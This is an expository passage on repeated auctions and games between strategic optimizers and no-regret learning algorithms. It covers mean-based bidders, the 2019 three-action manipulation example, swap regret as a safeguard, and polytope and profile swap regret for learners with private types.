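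In the example, the best solution gives the bidder the item in two thirds of the rounds where its value is 1/4 and in every round where it has one of the other two values. The seller can achieve this with a first-price auction whose *reserve price*, the lowest bid it accepts, falls during the game. In a game of 12,000 rounds, the reserve is 1/2 for the first 4,000 rounds and 1/4 after that.

With value 1/4, the buyer bids 1/4 and wins the last 8,000 rounds. With value 1/2, it bids 1/2 at first, gaining nothing, and switches to 1/4 as soon as that bid starts to win. With value 1, it gains 1/2 per round from the higher bid from the start, and would gain 3/4 per round from the lower bid, but only from round 4,001 onwards. Both scores reach 6,000 in the very last round, so the buyer bids 1/2 throughout the game. (In the general version, the seller charges slightly less than the bid, so that a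 buyer who bids its full value still has a small reason to do so.)

Weighted by their probabilities, the three values bring in 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500, for a total of 3,500, or 7T/24. A buyer with value 1/2 and a buyer with value 1 both get the item in every round, but the first pays 1/3 on average and the second pays 1/2. If the second could copy the first, it would save 1/6 per round. Since value 1 occurs a quarter of the time, the buyer's inability to do so earns the seller an extra 1/24 per round, which is the difference between 7/24 and the monopoly revenue of 1/4.

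The gap to either benchmark can be much larger. The *equal-revenue distribution* has values between 1 and H, and the value is at least p with probability 1/p, so every fixed price in that range earns exactly 1 per round on average. The welfare is of order ln H, and Braverman and colleagues show that the revenue from a mean-based buyer who never overbids is of order ln ln H. For H = 1,000,000, their upper bound on this revenue is about 3.7 per round, compared with a welfare of 14.8.

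This limit depends on the rule that higher bids must win at least as often as lower ones. If the seller may break that rule, another schedule from Braverman and colleagues takes nearly the whole value even from a mean-based buyer who never overbids.

### A learner that can imitate lower values

In the first example, a buyer with value 1/2 kept paying 1 until it had lost its entire gain of 3,000 points. If it had imitated the copy of its rule for value 1/4, it would have stopped buying after round 8,000 and kept 2,000 points.

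Braverman and colleagues build this possibility into the learning rule, which keeps a separate copy for each value the buyer might have. Each copy can choose an ordinary bid or an extra action for any lower value, such as "bid as if the value were 1/4". If a copy picks an extra action, the buyer uses the bid from the copy for that lower value but does not update that copy. The copies can use any no-regret rule. The buyer then has low regret against every fixed bid and against the changing bids it would have made with a lower value.

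Against the schedule with free and overpriced rounds, a buyer with value 1/2 now stops paying soon after round 8,000. A buyer with value 1 is indifferent because the price equals its value. The seller gets 2,000 up to round 8,000 and at most 1,000 afterwards, so its total is at most the monopoly revenue of 3,000.

The general proof turns the whole game into a single sale. Let $h_i$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with value $v_i$ wins, and $r_i$ its average payment. Apart from small regret terms, the new rule guarantees

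$$v_j h_j - r_j \ge v_j h_i - r_i \quad\text{for } i<j, \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_i h_i - r_i \ge 0 .$$

A seller could offer these pairs as a menu in one round, in which the buyer pays $r_i$ and gets the item with probability $h_i$. The inequalities imply that no buyer prefers an option meant for a lower value. A buyer might still prefer an option meant for a higher value, which would reduce revenue if that option were cheaper. The proof therefore removes every option that costs less than one meant for a lower value. After that, a buyer who switches to an option meant for a higher value pays at least as much. The menu thus earns at least what the seller earned per round from the learner, and Myerson's theorem implies that it cannot earn more than monopoly revenue.

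The seller's total revenue is then at most monopoly revenue plus a term of order $T^{3/4}$ if the underlying rule has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. This bound holds even if the seller reacts to the buyer's behaviour during the game. The construction resembles rules with low swap regret, except that it swaps values instead of actions.

*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the buyer can get the same protection from any no-regret rule, including Hedge, by applying it to a different set of choices. The buyer divides its distribution of values into consecutive shares, one for each bid, instead of running a copy of the rule for each value. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for the bids 0, 1/2 and 1, it bids 0 when its value is in the lower half of the distribution, 1/2 in the next 30% and 1 in the top 20%. The shares add up to 100%, like Hedge's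 probabilities, so Hedge can set them directly. The payoff Hedge receives for each bid is the effect that a small increase in that bid's share would have on the buyer's expected gain.

Zhao compares each round with a truthful auction and proves that the learner's regret keeps the seller's total excess revenue over those auctions small. None of the truthful auctions earns more than Myerson's optimal auction, which earns the monopoly revenue when there is a single buyer. With Hedge, the total excess over T rounds is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ per bidder, where K is the number of possible bids. Kumar and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for online gradient descent in first-price auctions. Zhao's result holds even if the seller changes the format in every round, as long as higher bids win at least as often and a bid of 0 costs nothing.

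A buyer using Hedge can lose all its gains if it runs one copy per value, but is safe if it uses Hedge to learn the shares. Zhao stresses that the protection comes from how the buyer sets up its choices, not from any new property of Hedge. The result depends on the structure of single-item auctions and does not extend to games in general.

### Several learning buyers

With more than one buyer, the seller can earn at most the expected highest value among them. To earn that much, it has to charge each winner its full value, which was all the single-buyer auction had to do. It also has to give the item to the buyer who values it most, so it has to make buyers with different values bid differently.

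Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, solve the problem for any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. Their auction runs in phases. The first half of each phase is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the second half, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the difference between the two bids. If a buyer with value 0.6 beats one with value 0.2, it pays 0.2 in the first half and 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1 in the second, for an average of 0.6, its full value.

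The auction changes what the options mean so that a buyer that has gained nothing from its bid over a whole phase still has a reason to continue. Each option stands for the lowest value in one phase, the next-lowest in the following phase, and so on up to the highest, and then becomes very expensive. For a buyer with value 0.6, an option's score rises in the phases when it stands for less than 0.6, stays level while it stands for 0.6, and then falls. The option that currently stands for 0.6 therefore always has the highest score, but by the end of the phase the option that will stand for 0.6 next has an equal score. The second-price auction at the start of the new phase breaks the tie, since bidding one's true value is optimal there.

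The first few phases only put the scores in order, and the seller may lose revenue in them. With four possible values and 400 phases, the loss is at most about 1% of the total.

The best auction for several buyers who never overbid is unknown. Cai and colleagues show that the natural extension of the earlier linear program permits outcomes that no auction can produce. They also show that a falling reserve is not always optimal, because another auction earns more in some cases with two buyers. The achievable outcomes do not always form a convex set, at least when the permitted bids are the possible values, so no linear program can describe them exactly in general.

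### A rival bidder as the optimizer

Unlike the seller in these auctions, who can change the rules every round, a rival bidder can only choose its own bids. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies a repeated first-price auction between a mean-based, low-regret learner and an optimizer who knows it faces such a learner, with ties going to the learner.

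Suppose the item is worth 1 to the optimizer and always 2 to the learner. The optimizer wants the learner to bid 0 so that the optimizer can win cheaply. It can bid 0 half the time and spread its other bids between 0 and 1 so that a share 1/(2 − x) of all its bids is at most x. A learner who bids x then gains 2 − x with probability 1/(2 − x), so its average gain is 1 for every x from 0 to 1. If the optimizer bids 0 slightly more often, the learner strictly prefers to bid 0. The optimizer then wins almost half the rounds and earns about 0.19 per round, close to the Stackelberg value of about 0.21.

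When the learner's value is fixed and known, the optimizer gains nothing substantial by changing strategy during the game. Rubinstein and Zhao prove this by altering an arbitrary sequence of the optimizer's bids. They add a short run of zeros at the start and replace with 0 any bid that would have lost or that exceeds the optimizer's value. These changes improve the learner's scores for low bids, so it bids no higher than before, and the optimizer loses almost nothing. In the altered sequence, the optimizer's bids above 0 nearly always win, so the learner would have done about as well by always bidding 0. Because the learner also has low regret, bidding 0 is close to a best response to the optimizer's average mix of bids. The optimizer would have earned about as much by playing that mix in every round, and a fixed mix cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value.

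The result changes when the learner's value is private and varies. In Rubinstein and Zhao's example, the possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each is twice as likely as the one before, except for the highest. A learner with a high value loses more by missing an item, so the optimizer can outbid it only rarely without prompting it to raise its bid. An optimizer with a fixed strategy has to choose how often to outbid the learner. If it does so rarely, it wins too little against low values, and if it does so often, learners with high values stop bidding 0.

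The bidder can bid cautiously at first and aggressively later. In a game of 10,000 rounds, it bids 0 for about 5,000 rounds and then makes positive bids in phases.

| Learner's value | Bids 0 until about round | Rounds the optimizer wins by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,714 | 714 |
| 4 | 6,667 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The table again treats each value as if it came up in every round. By round 6,667, a learner with value 4 would have gained 4 in each of 5,000 rounds by always bidding 0, or 3 in each of 6,667 rounds by always bidding 1. Both totals are about 20,000, so the learner has no reason to bid more before that round.

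Each time the value doubles, the optimizer wins somewhat less than half as many rounds, but the value is twice as likely, so every value contributes a similar amount. A fixed strategy can collect this amount from essentially one value, while the time-varying strategy collects a constant fraction of it from each. The optimizer's advantage over the Stackelberg value therefore grows in proportion to the number of values, which is the logarithm of the highest value. A learner with low *polytope swap regret*, an extension of swap regret to games with private values, would limit the optimizer to the Stackelberg value here as well.

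## 2019: a three-action game in which changing strategy midway beats any fixed one

The seller who took a learning buyer's gains could change the auction every round, and the rival bidder needed a learner whose value kept changing. Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value without either advantage. Their example uses one fixed payoff table, with two actions for the optimizer and three for the learner. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first, and e is a small positive number.

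| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, the only cell where the optimizer's payoff is positive. But the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2.

A fixed mixed strategy cannot avoid this. If the optimizer plays Top with probability q, the learner's expected payoff is (1 + e)q − 1 from Left, 1 − 2q from Mid and 0 from Right. Its best response depends on q as follows.

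| Probability of Top | Learner's best response | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 | 1 − 2q |
| Exactly 1/2 | Mid or Right | −2 or 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/2 and 1/(1 + e) | Right | 2 − 4q, which is negative | 0 |
| Above 1/(1 + e) | Left | 0 | (1 + e)q − 1 |

If the optimizer plays Top with probability exactly 1/(1 + e), the learner is indifferent between Left and Right, and the optimizer gets 0 if the learner plays Left. No mixture earns the optimizer more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0. An even mixture reaches this value if the learner breaks the resulting tie in favour of Right, and both players then get 0. Playing Top in every round also reaches it without relying on a tie, and earns the learner e per round.

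### One switch in 1,000 rounds

Let e be 0.1 and suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest score. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds.

| | Score of Left | Score of Mid | Score of Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| After round 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| After round 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

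The learner plays Left for the first 550 rounds, and the optimizer earns nothing. It then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of them, or 900 in total. (This assumes that the ties before round 1 and after round 550 go the optimizer's way, but each is worth at most 2 points.)

The learner gains 50 points in the first half, loses them by round 550, and gets 0 in every later round, for a total of 0. Playing only Mid or only Right would also have earned 0, and playing only Left would have lost 450, so the learner's regret is 0.

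The learner's swap regret is 450. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, the optimizer always played Bottom, and Mid would have earned the learner 1 each time. No replacement would have improved on Left in the first 550 rounds.

Hedge does not do much better. When the optimizer again splits 10,000 rounds evenly between Top and Bottom, it earns about 8,420 points on average against a Hedge learner with the earlier learning rate of 0.0296. The learner's regret is only about 15 points, but its swap regret is about 4,270.

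### A bound for every mean-based learner

Now suppose only that the learner is γ-mean-based, with γ small compared with e. Deng and colleagues prove their result by dividing the game into periods according to which actions are more than γT behind another. The version of their calculation below keeps e fixed and assumes the worst behaviour the definition allows in each period.

| Period | What the definition guarantees | Optimizer earns per round, at least |
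|---|---|---|
| First γT/e rounds of Top | Nothing, because Left is not yet far enough ahead of Right | −2 |
| Other rounds of Top | Mid and Right each have probability at most γ | −4γ |
| First (e/2 + γ)T rounds of Bottom | Mid has probability at most γ | −2γ |
| Next rounds of Bottom, until γT before the end | Left and Mid each have probability at most γ | 2 − 6γ |
| Last γT rounds | Nothing useful, because Mid has nearly caught up with Right | −2 |

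The profitable period lasts (1 − e)T/2 − 2γT rounds. Adding up all five periods, the optimizer's expected total is at least

$$\left(1 - e - \frac{2\gamma}{e} - 11\gamma\right)T.$$

Since γ goes to zero as T grows, the optimizer earns at least (1 − e)T − o(T), compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. With e = 0.1, the bound for a million rounds against Hedge, where γ is 0.0021, is about 835,000 points. For 10,000 rounds, where γ is 0.0144, it is about 4,540, far below the 8,420 that the optimizer actually earns against Hedge. The bound is lower because it must also hold for mean-based learners that choose the worst action for the optimizer whenever the scores are close.

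A smaller e shortens the wait between the first round of Bottom and the learner's move to Right, but Left then takes longer to pull ahead at the start. Deng and colleagues set e to the square root of γ, which makes both delays negligible in long games, so the optimizer's payoff approaches 1 per round. The learner's payoffs then depend slightly on its own rule, whereas with a fixed e the game is the same for every T.

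### Why the learner reacts so late

After 500 rounds of Top, Mid is 500 points behind Right. Each round of Bottom reduces the gap by one point, so Mid needs the entire second half to catch up. By round 900, Mid has been the learner's best action for 400 rounds in a row, but each of the 500 earlier rounds still counts as much as a recent one. This delays the learner's reaction, and the optimizer collects payoffs during the delay.

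Building up this delay would normally lose the optimizer points, because it gets −2 from Top when the learner plays Right. Left prevents this loss. If we remove Left, the learner plays Right from the start, and the optimizer loses 1,000 points in the first half and wins them back in the second. Its total is 0, the Stackelberg value of the smaller game. When the learner has only two actions, no other plan would beat that value by a linear amount.

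The order of moves matters a lot in the full game. An even mixture, like the single switch, plays Top in about 500 rounds and Bottom in about 500, and the final scores are the same on average. But under the mixture, Left falls behind from the beginning. If ties break in the optimizer's favor, the learner plays Right throughout, and the optimizer's gains from Bottom cancel its losses from Top. With a single switch, the optimizer plays all its Top rounds while the learner is playing Left, so it loses nothing in those rounds.

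These are the totals for 1,000 rounds, leaving out the short time a learner needs to settle against a fixed strategy.

| Optimizer's plan | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Top in every round | 0 | 100 |
| Top with probability 55% | −200 | 0 |
| Top with probability 50%, ties in the optimizer's favour | 0 | 0 |
| Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500 | 900 | 0 |

The learner's regret is 0 under both the even mixture and the single switch, although the optimizer earns 900 more from the switch.

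The optimizer has to time the switch to match the length of the game. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the optimizer would lose 2 points in every further round. It can't start again with Top either, because Left is 450 points behind Right by then and gains only 0.1 on it in each round of Top. The optimizer would lose 2 points per round for 4,500 rounds before the learner returned to Left.

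### Learners that forget

Online gradient descent would defeat this plan because it does not accumulate old payoffs. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would move straight from Left to Mid within 100 rounds of the switch, and the optimizer would lose 2 points in nearly every round after that.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) finds that a learner's long memory can also hinder the optimizer. If the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs, it has to find its Stackelberg strategy by watching how the learner responds.

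In the constructed games, the learner has safe actions that do reasonably well against many different optimizer actions. A mean-based learner may keep playing these until a single optimizer action dominates its whole history, so the optimizer must lengthen that history by a constant factor for each new observation. If the factor were 2, 20 observations would make the game about a million times longer. Against a learner with low swap regret, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of optimizer actions.

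But forgetting quickly is not enough to protect a learner. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) show this in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* with a game in which both players choose 1, 2 or 3. The optimizer earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 1 if its number comes right after the optimizer's (with 1 coming after 3), 1/2 if it is two steps ahead, and 0 if the numbers match. A number can be a best response for the learner only if the optimizer plays it at most a third of the time, so the Stackelberg value is 1/3.

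Suppose the learner uses online gradient descent and is currently playing 1. The optimizer also plays 1, and the learner gradually shifts its probability to 2. Once the learner plays only 2, the optimizer switches to 2, the learner starts shifting to 3, and so on around the circle. During each shift, the probability of a match falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the optimizer earns 1/2 per round on average.

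In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, each of the learner's moves took 633 rounds, and the optimizer switched 157 times and earned 0.498 per round. A single delay lasts less than 1% of this game, compared with nearly half of the game with Left, Mid and Right. But the optimizer starts a new delay as soon as the previous one ends, so the learner is always in the middle of a move and the small gains add up to a total proportional to T.

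### Predictable, exploitable or manipulable

Durmann and Kleber use the three-action game to argue that mean-based rules are "predictable" but not necessarily "exploitable". They go through the game period by period, as in the calculation above, but they add up the learner's payoffs instead of the optimizer's. With e equal to the square root of γ, they find that the learner earns at least

$$-\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{\gamma} + 2\gamma\right)T.$$

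The learner's best single action earns 0, so its regret is sublinear. The researchers think the optimizer benefits from predicting the learner's next move. They add that a predictable rule works like a commitment, which does not necessarily harm the player who makes it.

Hartline calls a learning rule *manipulable* if, in some game, the optimizer has a strategy that earns more per round than the Stackelberg value, by an amount that does not vanish as the game gets longer. The three-action game is enough to prove that all mean-based no-regret rules are manipulable. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) uses the same benchmark and describes it as what the optimizer could earn against a rational follower.

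Hartline's definition requires only one such game, so a manipulable rule may be safe in others. Brown and colleagues prove that in some games the optimizer cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, though it could against other no-regret learners. To earn more in these games, the optimizer needs a learner that regularly plays dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the optimizer does. A no-regret rule can keep playing them if it earns enough in other rounds, but a mean-based rule soon stops.

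Hartline's definition does not include the learner's payoff, so the optimizer's 900 points do not measure the learner's loss. The learner earns 0, which is the same as it would earn against an optimizer who plays the even mixture and 100 points less than it would earn against one who always plays Top. Both of these fixed strategies give the optimizer its Stackelberg value, so the learner's Stackelberg payoff is not unique in this game.

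Against the moves it actually faced, the learner could have earned 450 points by replacing Right with Mid, or 550 by playing the best action in every round. But it could not have earned these points by openly adopting a better rule. If the optimizer had expected the learner to move quickly to Mid, it would not have played 500 rounds of Bottom, because it would have lost about 1,000 points. Against a learner with low swap regret, the optimizer can earn no more than about 0, and it can achieve this without depending on a tie by always playing Top. The learner would then earn 100.

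By that comparison, the learner loses 100 points by using the mean-based rule, and the optimizer gains 900. With e = 0.01, the learner would lose only 10 points and the optimizer would gain 990. Durmann and Kleber are therefore right that the learner need not lose much in this game, but this does not follow from sublinear regret. If the learner's payoff from Top and Left were larger, its regret would still be sublinear, but its loss compared with facing an optimizer who always plays Top would grow with e.

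*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Stackelberg value as the benchmark with what the optimizer's best fixed mixture would earn against the same learner. The paper calls a learner non-manipulable if, whatever the optimizer's payoffs are, changing strategy during the game earns the optimizer no more per round in the long run than this benchmark. For low-regret learners without weakly dominated actions, this definition agrees with the one based on the Stackelberg value, because a fixed mixture already earns the optimizer that value.

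The two definitions can disagree about other learners. In the three-action game, if the learner always plays Right, the optimizer can earn 2 per round by always playing Bottom. This is more than the Stackelberg value, so the learner's rule is manipulable under Hartline's definition. It is not manipulable under the 2026 definition, because the optimizer gains nothing by changing strategy.

Collina and colleagues also give a reason, separate from the learner's losses, to care about changes in strategy. In their example, sellers on an online marketplace don't know exactly how its owner makes money, so they cannot reliably predict how the owner will change its behaviour over time. If the sellers' algorithms give the owner no reason to change its strategy, each seller faces a much simpler problem.

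## 2019 to 2025: low swap regret as a protection, and its limits

In every finite game, the optimizer's total gain over its Stackelberg value is at most a constant times the learner's swap regret, so a learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. In the three-action game, the constant is 2. The optimizer earned 900 points more than its Stackelberg value by switching from Top to Bottom, while the learner's swap regret was 450. No other plan could have earned the optimizer more at that level of swap regret.

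### Sorting the rounds by the learner's action

Deng and colleagues proved in 2019 that an optimizer earns at most VT + o(T) over T rounds against a learner with low swap regret, where V is the Stackelberg value. The bound holds for every optimizer strategy, including those that react to the learner's moves.

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let $n_b$ be the expected number of rounds in its group and $\alpha_b$ the optimizer's average mixture over those rounds. In the 1,000-round example, the optimizer plays Top in 500 rounds of the Left group and Bottom in the other 50, so $\alpha_{\text{Left}}$ is 91% Top. It plays Bottom in all 450 rounds of the Right group.

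Within a group, both players earn as much in total as if the optimizer had played $\alpha_b$ in every round. The best replacement for b is therefore a best response to $\alpha_b$, which would have earned the learner

$$s_b = \max_{b'} u_L(\alpha_b,b') - u_L(\alpha_b,b)$$

more per round. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each group, so the sum of all $n_b s_b$ is at most the expected swap regret.

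If $s_b$ is zero, b is a best response to $\alpha_b$, and by the definition of V the optimizer earns at most V per round in that group. If $s_b$ is slightly above zero, b is nearly a best response, and the optimizer may earn slightly more than V. The linear program that computes V also limits this excess. A positive $s_b$ loosens its constraints, and the best value of a linear program rises at most in proportion to such a change. So there is a constant C, which depends only on the payoff table, with

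$$u_O(\alpha_b,b) \le V + C s_b .$$

(If b is never a best response, $s_b$ cannot fall below some positive amount, and a large enough C covers this case too.) Adding up the groups gives

$$\sum_b n_b\,u_O(\alpha_b,b) \;\le\; VT + C\sum_b n_b s_b \;\le\; VT + C\cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SwapReg}].$$

In the example, Left is a best response to 91% Top, and the optimizer earns V = 0 in that group. In the group for Right, $s_b$ is 1 and the optimizer earns 2 per round.

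Deng and colleagues instead finish the proof by arguing that the groups with a positive $s_b$ contain only o(T) rounds in total. This requires $s_b$ to stay above some fixed positive level as T grows, which it may not do. The proportional bound does not need this condition.

The constant C can be large. Hartline gives an example in which a regret of r lets the optimizer gain r/e, where e is a small payoff difference. In the simplest such game, the learner earns e more from Left than from Right, whatever the optimizer does, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learner plays Right and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0. With e = 0.01, a Hedge learner plays Right in about 2,560 of 10,000 rounds, because so small a difference shifts its weights toward Left slowly. Its regret is only 26 points, but the optimizer earns 2,560. The optimizer's average payoff per round falls from 0.26 over 10,000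 rounds to 0.03 over a million, so the guarantee holds in the long run but can take very many rounds to have much effect.

### Why the gain needs three actions

A learner with only two actions, A and B, has low swap regret whenever it has low regret. Playing A throughout would change only the rounds in which the learner played B, so its gain from replacing B with A is at most its regret, and likewise for replacing A with B. Its swap regret is therefore at most twice its regret, and if its regret is low, no optimizer can earn more than VT + o(T) against it.

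This argument fails with three actions. In the three-action game, playing Mid throughout would have replaced both Left and Right, and the 450 points lost by replacing Left would have cancelled the gain from replacing Right.

### Blum and Mansour's separate records

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any low-regret rule into one with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the rule for each of its N actions. The copy for action i is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays i. In round t, it recommends playing the N actions with probabilities $q_{i1}, \dots, q_{iN}$, which may favour i itself.

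The learner has to combine the N recommendations into one set of probabilities p. It chooses p so that

$$p_j = \sum_{i} p_i\,q_{ij}\quad\text{for every action } j.$$

This is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps from i to j with probability $q_{ij}$. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The copy for A recommends A with probability 90%, the copy for B recommends A with probability 30%, and each otherwise recommends B. The solution is to play A with probability 75% and B with probability 25%. Drawing an action from p and playing it gives the same probabilities as drawing an action from p and then following its copy's recommendation.

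After the round, the learner passes the payoffs on to every copy, multiplied by $p_i$ for copy i. If copy i has regret of at most $R_i$, then

$$\sum_t p_{i,t}\sum_j q_{ij,t}\,r_{j,t} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_t p_{i,t}\,r_{j,t} - R_i .$$

Summing these inequalities over all copies gives the learner's expected earnings on the left side, by the choice of p. The right side is what the learner would have earned with the best replacement for each action, minus the sum of all $R_i$. The learner's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of all $R_i$.

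In the three-action game, these separate records remove most of the delay that the optimizer exploits. Most rounds in which the optimizer plays Top count towards the copy for Left, because the learner is playing Left at the time. Few of them count towards the copy for Right, so it recommends Mid soon after the optimizer starts playing Bottom.

### What the protection costs

If the copies use Hedge, the earlier proof for Hedge also gives the size of the swap regret. The payoffs that copy i receives in a round range only from 0 to $p_i$, so the term for overreaction shrinks from η/8 to $\eta p_i^2/8$. The squares of the probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total for all copies is at most

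$$\frac{N\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{TN\ln N}{2}}\ \text{ with the best } \eta .$$

This is Hedge's bound on ordinary regret multiplied by $\sqrt N$, and it matches the rate that Mansour and colleagues give for the construction. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 128 points instead of 74. It doubles to 257 in the three-action game, where payoffs range from −1 to 1. Since C is 2 in that game, no plan can earn the optimizer more than about 510 points, whereas it earned 8,420 against Hedge.

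Guaranteeing low swap regret takes much more time and memory when there are many actions. For 1,000 actions, Hedge guarantees average regret of 0.01 after about 34,500 rounds, but the same guarantee for swap regret takes about 34.5 million rounds. The learner must also store a million scores instead of a thousand, because each of the 1,000 copies keeps a score for every action, and it must solve for p in every round.

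In 2023, Dagan and colleagues and, independently, Peng and Rubinstein showed how to avoid the factor of N. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, both groups proved that a learner can achieve low swap regret in any setting where it can achieve low regret, even with an enormous number of actions. But the number of rounds required grows exponentially as the permitted average swap regret shrinks, so halving that regret can square the number of rounds. Later work proved that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in games where players move several times in sequence.

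### Every other learner is open to some optimizer

Mansour and colleagues proved in 2022 that a learner needs low swap regret to be safe in every game. For any rule with swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, they construct a game in which the optimizer earns R/2 more than VT against that rule.

Take the bad sequence and the replacement π that shows its swap regret. In the constructed game, the optimizer has one action for each round of the sequence, and action i gives the learner the payoffs $r_{j,i}$ of round i. The optimizer's own payoff is half of what the learner would gain by following π:

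$$u_O(i,j) = \tfrac12\left(r_{\pi(j),i} - r_{j,i}\right).$$

If the optimizer plays its actions in order, the learner faces the bad sequence and responds as before, so the optimizer earns R/2 in total. A fixed mixed strategy earns the optimizer nothing, because the learner plays a best response and cannot gain by replacing it. The Stackelberg value is therefore at most 0.

A game with T actions for the optimizer would be unwieldy, so Mansour and colleagues reduce the number to $2^N$. They keep only actions that give the learner −1 or 1 for each of its N choices, since mixtures of these can reproduce any list of payoffs between −1 and 1.

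The recipe can be applied to the three-action game by taking the replacement of Right with Mid. The optimizer then gets −1/2 from Top and 1/2 from Bottom when the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. These are the payoffs of the 2019 example divided by four, except that the optimizer no longer loses anything when the learner plays Mid. The single switch earns the optimizer 225, half of 450.

Together, the two theorems show that a learner holds every optimizer to VT + o(T) in all *normal-form games* exactly when it has low swap regret. Such games have a single payoff table and no private information. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the equivalence remains true if the learner's payoffs are fixed and only the optimizer's payoffs can vary.

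### Private information

In auctions and many other markets, the learner has a *type*, such as its value for the item, that is drawn anew in each round and hidden from the optimizer. Mansour and colleagues show that such a learner is not safe even if it runs a separate low-swap-regret rule for each type.

Suppose the learner has one of two equally likely types. Both players choose Heads or Tails, and the learner can also choose Safe.

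| | Learner earns if it matches | If it does not match | If it plays Safe | Optimizer earns 1 if the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | matches |
| **Type 2** | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | plays Safe |

The optimizer's best fixed strategy is to play Heads 60% of the time. Type 1 then plays Heads and matches in 60% of rounds, and type 2 is still willing to play Safe, so the optimizer earns (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 per round. If the optimizer played Heads more often, type 2 would switch to Heads.

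Now suppose the optimizer alternates between Heads and Tails. The rule for type 1 may match it every time, while the rule for type 2 always plays Safe. Neither has any swap regret, because type 1 always earns the maximum and type 2 would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.6 by replacing Safe with Heads or Tails. Each rule can switch to Blum and Mansour's as soon as the optimizer stops alternating, so both have low swap regret on every sequence. The optimizer earns 1 per round. Type 1 responds to a sequence of pure actions and type 2 to an even mixture, and no fixed strategy can be both pure and evenly mixed.

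Mansour and colleagues prove that separate rules still provide some protection, because the optimizer can earn no more than it could if it knew the type in each round and chose a fixed strategy for each type. In the example this limit is 1, so it does not protect the learner.

Their remedy is to measure regret across all types together. A *pure plan* assigns one action to each type. The learner above used the plan "Heads for type 1, Safe for type 2" in half of the rounds, and the optimizer always played Heads in those rounds. Replacing that plan with "Heads for both types" would have earned type 2 an additional 0.4. With the same correction for Tails, the learner would have gained an average of 0.2 per round, exactly the optimizer's gain over the Stackelberg value.

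*Polytope swap regret* is what the learner could have gained by replacing each pure plan with another. The definition has to deal with an ambiguity when plans are mixed. If both types play Heads or Tails with equal probability, one can describe this as an even mixture of "both Heads" and "both Tails", or of the two plans in which the types differ. Polytope swap regret uses whichever description, round by round, makes the result smallest:

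$$\mathrm{PolySwapReg}=\min_{\text{descriptions}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \bigl(\text{earnings after replacing plans by }\pi\bigr)-\bigl(\text{actual earnings}\bigr).$$

If this regret is low, the optimizer earns at most VT + o(T) in every game with private types on the learner's side. The learner can keep it low by treating each pure plan as an action and running Blum and Mansour's construction on all the plans, but even ten types and ten actions make ten billion plans. The bidding rule that imitates lower values avoids handling every plan, but only because auctions have a special structure.

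Mansour and colleagues left open whether low polytope swap regret is also necessary. Rubinstein and Zhao proved in 2024 that it is, provided no type's probability shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. If a rule has linear polytope swap regret in some game, then in another game an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by a linear amount. That game may give the optimizer more actions than the original. Rubinstein and Zhao show that this is sometimes unavoidable, because a rule can have high polytope swap regret and still be safe in every game with the original number of optimizer actions.

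### Profile swap regret

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proposed a weaker condition in 2025 that fits a given game more closely. They start from a table of averages over the whole game. For each type, it records how often each action of the optimizer was paired with each action the learner would have played as that type. The table omits which actions the different types would have played in the same round, but it is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs.

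The next step is to split the table into parts. Each part k stands for a share $\lambda_k$ of the game in which the learner used one mixed plan $x_k$ against one mixture $y_k$. *Profile swap regret* is what the learner could have gained by playing a best response in each part, for the split that makes this smallest:

$$\mathrm{ProfSwapReg}=T\cdot\min_{\text{splits}}\ \sum_k \lambda_k\Bigl(\max_{x}u_L(x,y_k)-u_L(x_k,y_k)\Bigr).$$

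The parts need not correspond to actual stretches of play. But in the Heads and Tails example, type 1 matched every time, so every split has to separate Heads from Tails. The profile swap regret is again 0.2 per round.

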